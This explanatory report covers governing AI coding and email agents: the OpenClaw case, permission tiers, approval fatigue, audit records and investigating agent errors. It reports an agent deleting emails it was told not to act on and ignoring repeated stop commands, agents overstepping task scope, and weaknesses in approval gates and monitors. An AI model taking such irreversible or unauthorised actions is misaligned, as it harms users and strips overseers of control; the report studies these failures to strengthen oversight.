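In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Yue sent it four messages over three minutes, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand.

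Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to handle, the software replaces the earlier parts with a summary, which apparently left out the instruction to wait. The same instruction had worked on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake". A team could make the same mistake by testing an instruction file only in short sessions.

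Accounts of the damage vary. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the "hundreds". Kate Crawford, a professor who discussed the case at a technology conference, said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the screenshot suggests it was sparing recent emails and those on the list.

The cause matters more for assigning responsibility. According to the OECD summary, the agent ignored Yue's commands. If her explanation is right, the rule was no longer in the agent's working text when it started deleting, so at that point the agent was neither ignoring the rule nor taking it too literally. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages later.

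When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied, "I violated it", and promised it wouldn't happen again. That promise was part of the conversation, so the next compaction could have removed it too.

Cheong and colleagues write that a sentence in AGENTS.md records what a software team intends but does not enforce it. They recommend pairing such sentences with automatic checks that run before a change can merge. Yue's experience shows why the distinction between recording and enforcing an intention matters, but Cheong and colleagues derived their advice from a review of 33 philosophy papers and say that nobody has tested it with software teams.

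In the shop, the sentence "Never archive or erase a record under legal hold" is a rule. It becomes a gate if a separate program checks every proposed deletion against the legal department's list and refuses any that match. A test can enforce a rule on code in the same way, and Aporia turns a developer's recorded decision into such a test. An instruction to treat customers fairly can't become a gate because no program can reliably check it, so Cheong and colleagues would have the agent refer such choices to a person. They also advise naming an owner for the test files, because an agent that can edit the tests can weaken the gate.

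The same distinction casts doubt on Farrag's ranking of the controls. The Specification Governance Model treats a constitution as stricter than tests because it covers the whole project. But the AI model can lose or reinterpret a principle that the team calls non-negotiable, just as it can any other sentence it reads. Farrag does suggest turning some principles into automatic conditions for releasing software, such as a requirement that the tests pass first, and the constitution can block a violation only through conditions like these.

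A check before merging wouldn't have saved Yue's emails either, because the agent acted directly on the inbox and had no code to merge. She needed a restriction outside the conversation, such as an email account that let the agent read messages but not delete them.

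## Governing autonomy: what an agent may do without approval

Organisations control an agent's autonomy partly by restricting what it can do, for example by giving it read-only access to an inbox. These restrictions hold however the agent interprets its instructions. Organisations also require people to approve actions, but this works only if the approvers pay attention.

### Credentials, isolation and prompts

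An agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what it can do in other systems. If its database account can only read, the database will block a deletion however the agent interpreted the request. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and only the access its task needs. It also says users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. This rule helps less when an employee has more access than the job requires. Broad access played a part in incidents at Amazon and at PocketOS, a small software company.

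The organisation can also list the tools and commands an agent may use, and run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no connection to other systems. An agent in a sandbox with a copy of the shop's database could delete every customer record in the copy without affecting the shop.

When the organisation neither always allows nor always forbids an action, the software can ask a person for approval. IMDA describes the default settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent. CodeBuddy reads files without asking. It asks before it modifies files, and that approval lasts for the session. It also asks before it runs a command, but that approval is permanent for the project or the command. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, and it can ask again if a command looks riskier than a similar one the user has approved.

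Many agents also have modes that reduce approval prompts or switch them off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve an action once or grant permission for a session or longer. Anthropic added an Auto Mode to Claude Code partly because users were tiring of prompts. The paper also cites a comparison of five commercial agents, in which users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and letting a language model decide. A model that judges whether an action fits the request has to interpret the request, so it could misread "inactive" just as the agent did.

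IMDA prefers limits that ordinary software enforces to limits written into a prompt, particularly for risky actions. In a May 2026 case study on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, it warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits in a prompt. Farrag and Saber found that some product settings require a person to check, while others only advise it.

### The same sentence with different access

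Permissions determine how much a misreading costs. Let m be the probability that the agent misreads an instruction, and H the harm if the resulting action stands. Let r be the probability that somebody notices in time and can reverse the action, and R the cost of reversing it. The expected loss is then

m × [r × R + (1 − r) × H]

Suppose the shop's manager types "delete customers who have been inactive for two years", and the agent has a 10% chance of misreading it. As in the earlier examples, a mistake costs £20 to reverse, or £2,000 if nobody can reverse it.

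| What the agent can do | Chance of reversal | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer records and list those it would delete | Nothing to reverse | £0 |
| Move live records to an archive | 100% | £2 |
| Erase live records, with backups it can't reach | 90% | £21.80 |
| Erase live records and the backups | 0% | £200 |

The instruction and the chance of misreading it are the same in every row. Rewording the instruction so the agent misreads it half as often would reduce the largest loss from £200 to £100. Putting the backups out of the agent's reach would reduce it to £21.80, and would also protect against mistakes unrelated to wording.

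The chance of reversal, r, depends on how soon someone notices the error as well as on how long backups are kept. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices the deleted customer records for 60, r is zero. Read-only access can also cause harm. An agent that can read customer records and send data to outside services may disclose those records, and nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

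The formula leaves out the value of the work. If an agent can only list customers, the manager still has to delete them, so an organisation that gave every agent read-only access would lose much of the reason for having agents. The organisation therefore has to decide which tasks justify broader access.

### Levels of autonomy

One way to organise that decision is a scale of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The developer chooses the level, and the choice need not follow from the model's ability. The paper illustrates this by sketching how one agent could handle the same request at each level, using a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The sketches describe the levels without recommending any, so a developer can't use them to determine which level would be safest.

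IMDA draws on this work for a list of four arrangements:

- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and the person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database.
- The agent does the work and needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database, or when something fails.
- The agent does the work, and a person observes or audits it afterwards.

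*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives another scale, from level 0, where a machine follows a fixed routine, to level 5, where it has full autonomy in all conditions. At level 3, the agent decides when to hand control back to a person. This works only if the agent recognises when it can't handle a situation and acts on that, which agents in the clarification benchmarks didn't always do.

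Scales can also lead organisations to confuse what an agent can do with what it should be allowed to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead has the organisation assess an agent's capability on a five-level scale, then use the result to inform a separate decision about how much autonomy to allow. This seems right, because capability mainly affects m in the formula. A better model may misread fewer instructions, but it doesn't make an erased record any easier to recover.

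### Matching autonomy to risk

Singapore's framework starts from the task. Josephine Teo, the country's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first of its kind. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA revised the framework in May after more than 60 companies commented.

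The deploying organisation decides what an agent may do without approval. IMDA suggests that the organisation's leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams build and test the agent, and security teams set minimum protections. Users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA's criteria closely match the terms of the expected-loss formula. The impact of an error depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether somebody can undo the changes. The likelihood of an error depends on how freely the agent plans its own steps, how complex the task is, and how much untrusted outside material it encounters. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when the agent behaves unusually.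 If the supervisor is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

The evidence for the framework is mostly companies' accounts of their own practice. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of request to its IT department on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and software releases to live systems.

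Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a scheme but not that the scheme prevents mistakes. Dayos also classifies access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable. An administrator who withdraws access that the agent should not have granted can't make someone forget what they have already read.

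*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a stricter version for banks and other regulated businesses. A fixed rule assigns each coding task to one of three tiers based on whether a regulator treats the function as strategic, how directly the code affects customers, whether the organisation can undo the change without harming them, and whether personal data is involved. The last two columns show the middle of Kang's three sets of assumptions about a typical organisation. Speed is relative to an agent working without oversight.

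| Tier | Code it covers | Human approval | Share of tasks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic functions, such as credit approval | Before the agent starts and before release | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | Code that affects customers directly, or indirectly with personal data or irreversible changes | Before release | 20% | 85% |
| 3 | Other code, such as internal tools | None, but the organisation monitors the result | 70% | 98% |

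The organisation keeps the register of strategic functions, so it still makes the most important judgement. Each tier also requires its own records, which for Tier 1 include who reviewed the work, what they changed and why they approved it.

The average speed, weighted by share of tasks, is 91%, and Kang's other assumptions give results from 84% to 97%. These figures are the basis for the claim that tiered oversight preserves most of an agent's speed. Kang calls them analytical approximations and has no data from a working deployment. The bank in the examples is fictional, and no regulator has confirmed that the tiers would satisfy its rules.

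The shop's deletion program would expose gaps in the rule. Because the program handles personal data, it goes to Tier 2 if the shop says it indirectly supports a customer-facing system, but if the shop says it is purely internal, it can go to Tier 3, where nobody approves it, even though it permanently erases personal data. Kang describes Tier 3 as suitable only when every criterion indicates low impact, but the rule as written doesn't require that.

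Kang also intends doubtful cases to move up a tier, but the rule places customer-facing code in Tier 2 before it checks how certain the classification is. Such code therefore stays in Tier 2, rather than moving to Tier 1, even when the shop isn't sure whether it performs a strategic function. An organisation could correct both faults by reordering the tests and adding one for irreversible internal changes. It would be wise to do so before relying on Kang's short proofs that the rule is safe.

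### Permissions that change during the work

A tier covers a kind of task, but an agent may need more access for one step than for the rest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let an agent hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes, reversible work. For high-stakes work, the agent would receive access to the particular system only when needed, for the duration of the task, and with a person's approval if necessary.

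In the shop, the agent could read the customer table at any time. To archive the inactive customers, it would get permission to change only that table, and the permission would expire when the job ended. If it gave part of the job to a second agent, it could pass on only the access needed for that part.

Whoever delegates the task, a person or another agent, decides how much autonomy to give. The organisation writes the underlying rules as code, which it can check and keep under version control. Tomašev and colleagues would consider the agent's record as well as the stakes and reversibility. An agent with a good reputation would work with little intervention, and the system would automatically withdraw its access if that reputation suddenly fell. However, an agent's good record on routine work may be a poor guide to how it handles unusual instructions, which it seems most likely to misread.

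Tomašev and colleagues propose but do not test a design that draws on research into human organisations and established security practice. Limiting access to what a task requires is well tested in computer security, but the markets and reputation systems in which agents would hire one another are much more speculative.

Engin and Hand go further in *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025), questioning whether fixed categories are enough. They propose dimensional governance, which tracks how authority over decisions, autonomy in carrying them out, and accountability shift between people and AI over time. Those who govern the system set thresholds on these dimensions and step in as it approaches one. Engin and Hand's argument is conceptual, and they don't test whether thresholds would catch problems that fixed tiers miss.

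The idea might be useful because an agent's permissions can grow in small steps. The shop's agent might begin by suggesting database queries for an engineer to run. The engineer then lets it run read-only queries, permanently approves one kind of change, and schedules the job to run every night. Each step may have been sensible, but nobody decided that an agent should delete customer records unsupervised. A tier assigned at the start wouldn't reflect the added permissions unless somebody reviewed it.

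### How developers decide what to allow

All these schemes assume that somebody makes a considered decision about access. Salerno and colleagues studied how software practitioners respond when an agent asks for permission. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more to see whether they recognised the same patterns. They put the permission questions to only 107 of the people surveyed, because the others said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the participants may hold stronger views than most users.

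In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Yet 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, so at least a third said both. The interviews suggest this is because people felt confident about what they could see, such as the changed files, but less sure about what the agent had read or where their data went.

Respondents varied their decisions with the risk of the action:

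- 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.
- 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.
- 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% would never allow it.
- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the computer.

These preferences fit the expected-loss formula fairly well, but they come from a survey, and the habits people reported were less strict. When asked about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work planned to read nothing, test the result and release it.

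A permission can also be broader than the task the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. It had stayed within its permissions, so no prompt would have warned the user. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped requesting approval but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach.

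Prompts are only one part of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. All three researchers work for Microsoft, and 12 of the participants came from their own organisation, apparently also Microsoft. The study was exploratory and doesn't establish how common each practice is.

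Salerno and colleagues' survey gives rough figures for three of the four. 50.5% of respondents set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52.3% checked the output at the end. But 40.2% also let agents run with little active monitoring, so evidently many people vary their approach by task. Most said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky.

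Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time, but the tests may repeat the agent's misreading of the specification. Limits set in advance still give the developer some protection in that case, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the mistake.

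### Reflex clicks and the case for fewer gates

The usual objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Salerno and colleagues quote an interviewee who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. They also cite a report on Claude Code in which users approved 93% of permission prompts.

That figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, seven of which a careful person would refuse. A reviewer who judged every request correctly would approve 93%, and so would one who refused seven at random, but the second would let through about 6.5 of the seven bad requests on average. An organisation can't tell these reviewers apart unless it knows which requests were bad.

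IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. Kang instead treats a low rejection rate as one condition for relaxing oversight. Code can move to a less strict tier after at least 20 consecutive releases without problems if, among other conditions, reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the agent's proposals. By IMDA's reasoning, a rate that low might be a reason to check the reviewers first. Twenty clean releases are also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that failed 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of producing them. Kang does suggest monitoring how long reviews take, which would help identify tired reviewers.

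An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, provides stronger evidence of a problem. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote their own rules about consequences in advance. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Approval prompts answered in this way do little to prevent harm, though they do leave a record of who gave approval. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a process merely to absorb liability.

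The main response is to require fewer approvals and reserve them for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, four of which are irreversible, and a person has 30 minutes to review them. Reviewing every request leaves nine seconds for each, while reviewing only the irreversible ones leaves seven and a half minutes, long enough to ask whether any of the customers are under legal hold. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose letting routine work proceed without interruption and requiring more effort from the person, such as a written justification, for uncertain or critical steps.

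Yan's experiment complicates this reply. The people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or used a model's review. The rule-writers mostly chose "ask", so the decisions went back to approval prompts. The result suggests that organisations shouldn't leave each user to decide where to put gates on irreversible actions, though it doesn't show that such gates fail. Somebody who knows about the shop's lawsuit is better placed to make that decision than an employee who wants the database to run faster.

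Reversible actions still need some attention because small errors add up. If an agent has a 10% chance of misreading each instruction and each mistake costs £20 to reverse, 100 unchecked actions cost £200 on average, as much as the single unchecked erasure. Dayos's audits every two weeks are one way to catch such errors without interrupting anyone. An early mistake can also spoil everything that follows it. In another study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred to confirm steps partway through a task instead of approving everything at the end.

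It can also be hard to tell from a prompt whether an action is reversible. Deleting a file matters little if a recent copy exists, but sending one email can commit a company to a contract. Salerno and colleagues suggest including in each prompt whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when they can't. In the shop, the manager could learn from the prompt that the agent is about to erase the customers' records permanently and that no backup exists.

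## What the records show about who decided and who checked

Suppose the manager approves the erasure, and the agent deletes every matching customer record, including that of the customer who is suing the shop. Eight months later the shop's lawyers ask for that record, and somebody has to find out how it disappeared. The software may have recorded that the manager clicked "approve", but unless it also kept the wording of the prompt, nobody can tell whether the manager saw a warning that the deletion was permanent.

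### What an investigator would look for

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Where it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| The request, standing instructions and instruction file | Did anyone mention legal holds? | Version history for the instruction file, the session log for the rest |
| The model and its version | Can the investigator repeat the run? | The session log, or a label on the commit |
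| The agent's actions | Did it open the legal department's list? | The session log |
| The open choices it settled | Who decided that "inactive" meant no login? | A decision record if the team kept one, otherwise only the code and the log |
| Each approval, and the settings in force | Who could have stopped the program? | The pull request and the platform's audit log |
| What the approver saw | Did the approver have a fair chance of noticing? | Often nowhere |

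Establishing who decided and who checked depends largely on the session log. Kainan and Hershman write that the software that runs agents already keeps transcripts, but a transcript that doesn't name the commit it led to is "only a pile of logs". An investigator who starts from a faulty query may have thousands of transcripts and no quick way to find the right one.

### Nine events and five questions

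Farrag and Saber examined what vendors say their products record. For the September 2026 version of their study, they collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct. These included product documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's pages on the controls that apply to any tool, and 18 policy documents from seven vendors.

They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automatic checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. They then looked for answers on five dimensions of accountability:

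- Authority: who may do this?
- Execution: who did it, and under whose name?
- Verification: who has to check, and does the work wait for the check?
- Consequence: whom do the vendor's terms make responsible for the output?
- Record: what remains afterwards to show that the event happened?

The product documentation answers most of these questions. Farrag and Saber looked for information on 92 combinations of tool, event and dimension, and found nothing for only nine. Eight of those gaps concerned plan approval or deployment. The 92 combinations exclude consequence, which the terms don't assign event by event. The policy documents are much less specific. None of them contains the vocabulary for five of the nine events, and the words for the other four appear only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a licence. The terms therefore assign responsibility for an agent's output in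 general, without connecting it to any step at which somebody could check that output.

One researcher did most of the classification. A second, who hadn't seen the first set of labels, classified 13 of the checks that the vendors describe and agreed with the first on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a check compels and 0.75 for who performs it. These values are rough because there were so few items, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.44 to 1. Both disagreements concerned a single GitHub rule. The second researcher couldn't find the quoted sentence in the archive because the page had failed to download.

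### Whether a check compels, and who performs it

Governance frameworks usually place oversight on one scale, from a person approving everything to a person watching from a distance. Farrag and Saber found a product that didn't fit on it, so they split the scale into two questions: does the work have to wait for the check, which would make the check a gate, and does a person perform the check?

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
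|---|---|---|
| The work waits | GitHub holds automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person allows them to run | Cursor's agent approves a pull request, or withholds approval, according to its risk |
| The work doesn't wait | Anthropic advises users to review Claude's changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot looks for faults in each pull request |

A check that requires human approval can still be weak. GitHub's default setting requires someone to click a button before the workflows run, but that person can approve them without reading the code.

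Claude Code's auto mode is harder to classify. A second model reviews the agent's actions and, by default, blocks it from merging a pull request that no human has approved. A person can then manually approve the action and retry it. Farrag and Saber count this as a human check because the work waits for a person, although a model decides which actions to block.

Organisations can switch most gates on or off, or let certain users bypass them. This was true of 13 of the 15 compelling mechanisms that Farrag and Saber tabulated. Vendors stated the default setting for only six, and the researchers had to infer the rest. An investigator therefore needs to know both which product the shop used and how it was configured on the day of the change.

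### Approvals that an agent issues

Only Cursor's product didn't fit the single scale. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, an agent can estimate the risk of a pull request, consult the project's written approval policies and the findings of Cursor's other AI reviewers, and then approve the change if its risk is no higher than a set maximum. Cursor says the product "does not replace a full code review".

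The agent won't approve a change if the other AI reviewers report something that needs a person's attention, and a pull request can't loosen the approval policy that applies to it. But if one of those reviewers skipped or never started reviewing the latest version of the change, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings.

It may also be hard to establish who chose the standard. On Cursor's Team plans, every team member can edit the settings, and if nobody writes approval instructions, the agent uses criteria that Cursor manages. If the shop's agent approved the deletion program, the approval could rest on a risk limit that any colleague might have raised the week before and on criteria that nobody at the shop wrote. To assign responsibility, the investigator would need the history of those settings as well as the approval.

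Other vendors now offer similar features. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an announcement from 1 September, describes a preview feature in which Copilot's approval can count towards the number a repository requires. It is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If a developer adds new commits, Copilot's approval lapses, as a person's would. cubic's *auto approval* is also off by default and has a trial mode that issues no real approvals. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes a beta feature that approves changes to which Greptile's own reviewer gave its highest score.

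Software has approved changes for years, for example when a bot accepts a routine update because its version number fits a rule. Required tests have also long evaluated individual changes, but a passing test isn't an approval. Farrag and Saber argue that the new products do both, evaluating each change and then issuing an approval that the documented record doesn't distinguish from a person's judgement.

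GitHub's audit log has a field for whether an AI agent performed an action. But Cursor's automation runs with the credentials of whoever configured it until the team takes it over, and then with a shared service account. It is unclear from the documents whether GitHub would mark actions under either account as an agent's. An investigator could mistake the agent's approval for the approval of the developer who set it up.

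### A duty to check that leaves no trace

Vendors' terms commonly make the user responsible for checking what the agent produces. Farrag and Saber's main finding is that nothing in the documents records whether the user did so, for any of the four tools at any of the nine events. The records show that somebody submitted a review, approved a change or merged it. If a developer reads every line but merges without submitting a review, the records don't show that the developer read anything.

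GitHub's audit log records an approval and a comment-only review as the same event, with the same fields, and keeps the entry for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed the change and on what basis.

The first part of that conclusion seems too strong. The pull request normally still shows who approved it, and studies such as Yu and colleagues' count approvals from pull requests. After eight months, the shop's investigator could probably still find the approver's name but not the basis for the approval, which would have been missing from the first day.

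A claim that no document contains something is easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber made eight narrower claims of this sort, and later readings of the same pages disproved five. They suggest judging their main finding with those errors in mind, though another reader rechecked the vendors' pages before they published it. The finding is also plausible because reading a change leaves no record by itself, and a compulsory "I have read this" tick-box would record only that someone ticked it.

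A short written reason would be more useful. If the reviewer had written "checked that the query excludes everyone on the legal department's list", an investigator could compare that sentence with the query. Even if the sentence were false, it would show that the reviewer had claimed to make that check.

Documentation can't establish what teams do in practice. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Only 15.4% of the merged requests showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Of the rejected requests, 33.1% contained no apparent reason for the decision. Some of those reviewers may have thought carefully and written nothing, so a missing record doesn't establish that a review was careless.

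### Whose name is on the work

Tools differ in whom they name as the author of a commit. GitHub records Copilot as the author of its commits and the person who started the task as co-author, with a link to the session log. Claude Code keeps the person as author and by default adds a line naming the model as co-author, though users can remove that line in the settings. When Claude Code replies to review comments, it posts under the person's account, and only a label in the text shows that the agent wrote the reply.

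Devin's commits appear under a bot's name. Cursor's commits carry a badge confirming they came from Cursor, but its documentation doesn't specify whether the agent or the person appears as author. Farrag and Saber found no definition of a label for agent authorship in the GitHub and Git documentation they collected, so each vendor has developed its own practice.

An investigator who searched the shop's history for commits by agents would therefore find Copilot's but could miss Claude Code's. The author's name is also a poor guide to responsibility. GitHub lists the person who assigned Copilot's task as only a co-author, but where a repository requires approvals, it treats that person as the author and doesn't count their approval of the resulting pull request. This makes sense, because they would otherwise be checking work they had ordered.

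### What a signed record can prove

Kainan and Hershman's proposal, agentic process evidence, is meant to connect an agent's sessions to the change they produced. It works in four steps:

1. Software outside the agent's control captures each session, including the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, and its tool calls with their results.
2. Once the commit exists, the software calculates a digest of each log. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log.
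3. The software writes a statement that lists the commit, the logs and their digests, and an accountable owner. It then signs the statement.
4. Before a merge or release, a gate checks the signature and the digests. It blocks the change if the evidence is missing or doesn't match.

With this in place, the shop's investigator could trace the faulty query to the exact sessions that produced it. Complete logs would show whether the agent had opened the list of legal holds. The log format can also record the model the developer requested separately from the model that ran, which would help when a vendor starts serving a different model under the same name.

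The statement must name an owner and the software that ran the agent, but it can still omit the model and the human reviewers, which are much of what the investigator wants. In one of Kainan and Hershman's examples, the owner and the only reviewer share an email address, so the statement records a developer reviewing their own work. In another, an agent reviews the code, the statement names no human reviewer, and the owner is a team mailbox. An organisation that adopted the scheme would benefit from requiring the statement to name the model and a human reviewer, and from requiring the owner and reviewer to be different people.

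Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature shows that an authorised signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or true. A signature also can't stop someone from deleting the record, though a gate that ran afterwards would detect that it was missing. The proposal also allows a second model to read the logs and sign a verdict on whether the agent followed company policy. That signature would protect the verdict from tampering but wouldn't make it correct. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report on the system in use.

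Related schemes have similar limits. Farrag and Saber note that in-toto and SLSA, two established frameworks for securing software builds, can show that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. A newer scheme called proof of execution combines an agent's limits with a tamper-evident history of its actions. A checker can confirm that the agent stayed within those limits, but not that someone chose them well. For example, if the shop's limits allowed the agent to delete customer records, the proof would confirm that the deletion was permitted.

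A signed log also can't prove that anyone understood what they approved. If it shows that the manager had the permission prompt open for four seconds, that is good evidence that the manager didn't study the list of customers. Four minutes would be much weaker evidence that the manager did study it, since they might have been doing something else.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure label

An easier remedy is to label changes written with AI help. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried this for part of 2026. Contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. The rule grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and was added to the documentation with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

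In a July discussion, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for the label to name the model. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He wasn't sure that the label would ever prove useful for either purpose.

Other developers thought naming the model was free advertising, and proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". Konstantin Ryabitsev had tried adding what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests, which would have helped reviewers more than a product name. When Corbet circulated the shorter version, he noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting changes.

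By October the label was close to failing. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in the Linux 7.3 cycle carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. A label was still useful evidence of AI use, but an investigator could infer very little from a missing one, because if half of all commits had involved AI, 44% of the unlabeled ones would have too.

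The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer calls for the label. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the covering message instead of the permanent change history. The blogger objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI introduced them. That is a fair complaint about the principle, but the label couldn't have settled the question either, because it appeared on only a tenth of the commits.

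The kernel's existing sign-off rule is more useful for accountability. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies their right to submit the code, and AI agents may not add one. The person who signs must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The line identifies who is responsible even when nobody disclosed the use of AI, but it doesn't show that the person reviewed the code. Farrag and Saber found the same gap in commercial products.

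The documentation also requires an AI assistant that fixes a bug to state explicitly if it couldn't build or test the fix. Unlike the name of a model, this statement gives a reviewer something to act on immediately.

### Asking the agent why it did it

With so much missing from the record, an investigator may want to ask the agent. Breunig reports that this often helps, because the answer can point to forgotten text hundreds of lines earlier in the session. But he advises caution, because in his experience a model almost always apologises when a user confronts it, even if its choice was good.

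After an AI agent deleted Summer Yue's emails, it produced a message admitting that it had broken a rule. By her account, the software had already dropped that rule from the text the model was working from. An investigator who accepted the admission would have looked for why the model ignored the rule and missed the fault in the software.

Breunig also quotes two findings from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. When researchers asked the model about the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, it endorsed the document but added in every response that its endorsement shouldn't be trusted because it had been trained on the text. In interviews about the model's welfare, some answers repeated text from the internet almost word for word. These findings show that training can supply a fluent answer about the model itself, but the tests concerned the model's attitudes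 and don't measure how accurately it explains a database query.

The shop's problem is closer to what happened in Li and colleagues' freelance tests, where agents sometimes explained a requirement correctly and then failed to implement it. If an investigator asked such an agent what its program did, the agent might accurately describe the requirement even though the program didn't meet it.

The reasoning the agent wrote while working is better evidence, because it came before anyone complained. Wang and Zhang could see from such reasoning that an agent had considered a requirement before departing from it, though written reasoning may still omit something that influenced the choice.

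An agent's later explanation is most useful as a lead for the investigator to test. Suppose the shop's agent attributes its choice of logins to a comment in the database code. The session log can show whether the agent opened that file before it wrote the query. If it did, the investigator can run the same task 20 times with the comment and 20 times without it. If the agent chooses logins in 18 runs with the comment and five without, the comment probably mattered. The comparison requires the original prompt, the original files and the same model, so a shop that kept only the manager's approval couldn't run it.

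## Tracing an error to people, organisation, vendor or model

With good logs, the shop can reconstruct how the agent came to erase the record of the customer who is suing the shop, but it still has to decide whose error that was. The manager wrote the sentence, the agent interpreted it, an administrator gave the agent access to live records, and a colleague may have approved the query.

### Six questions for an investigator

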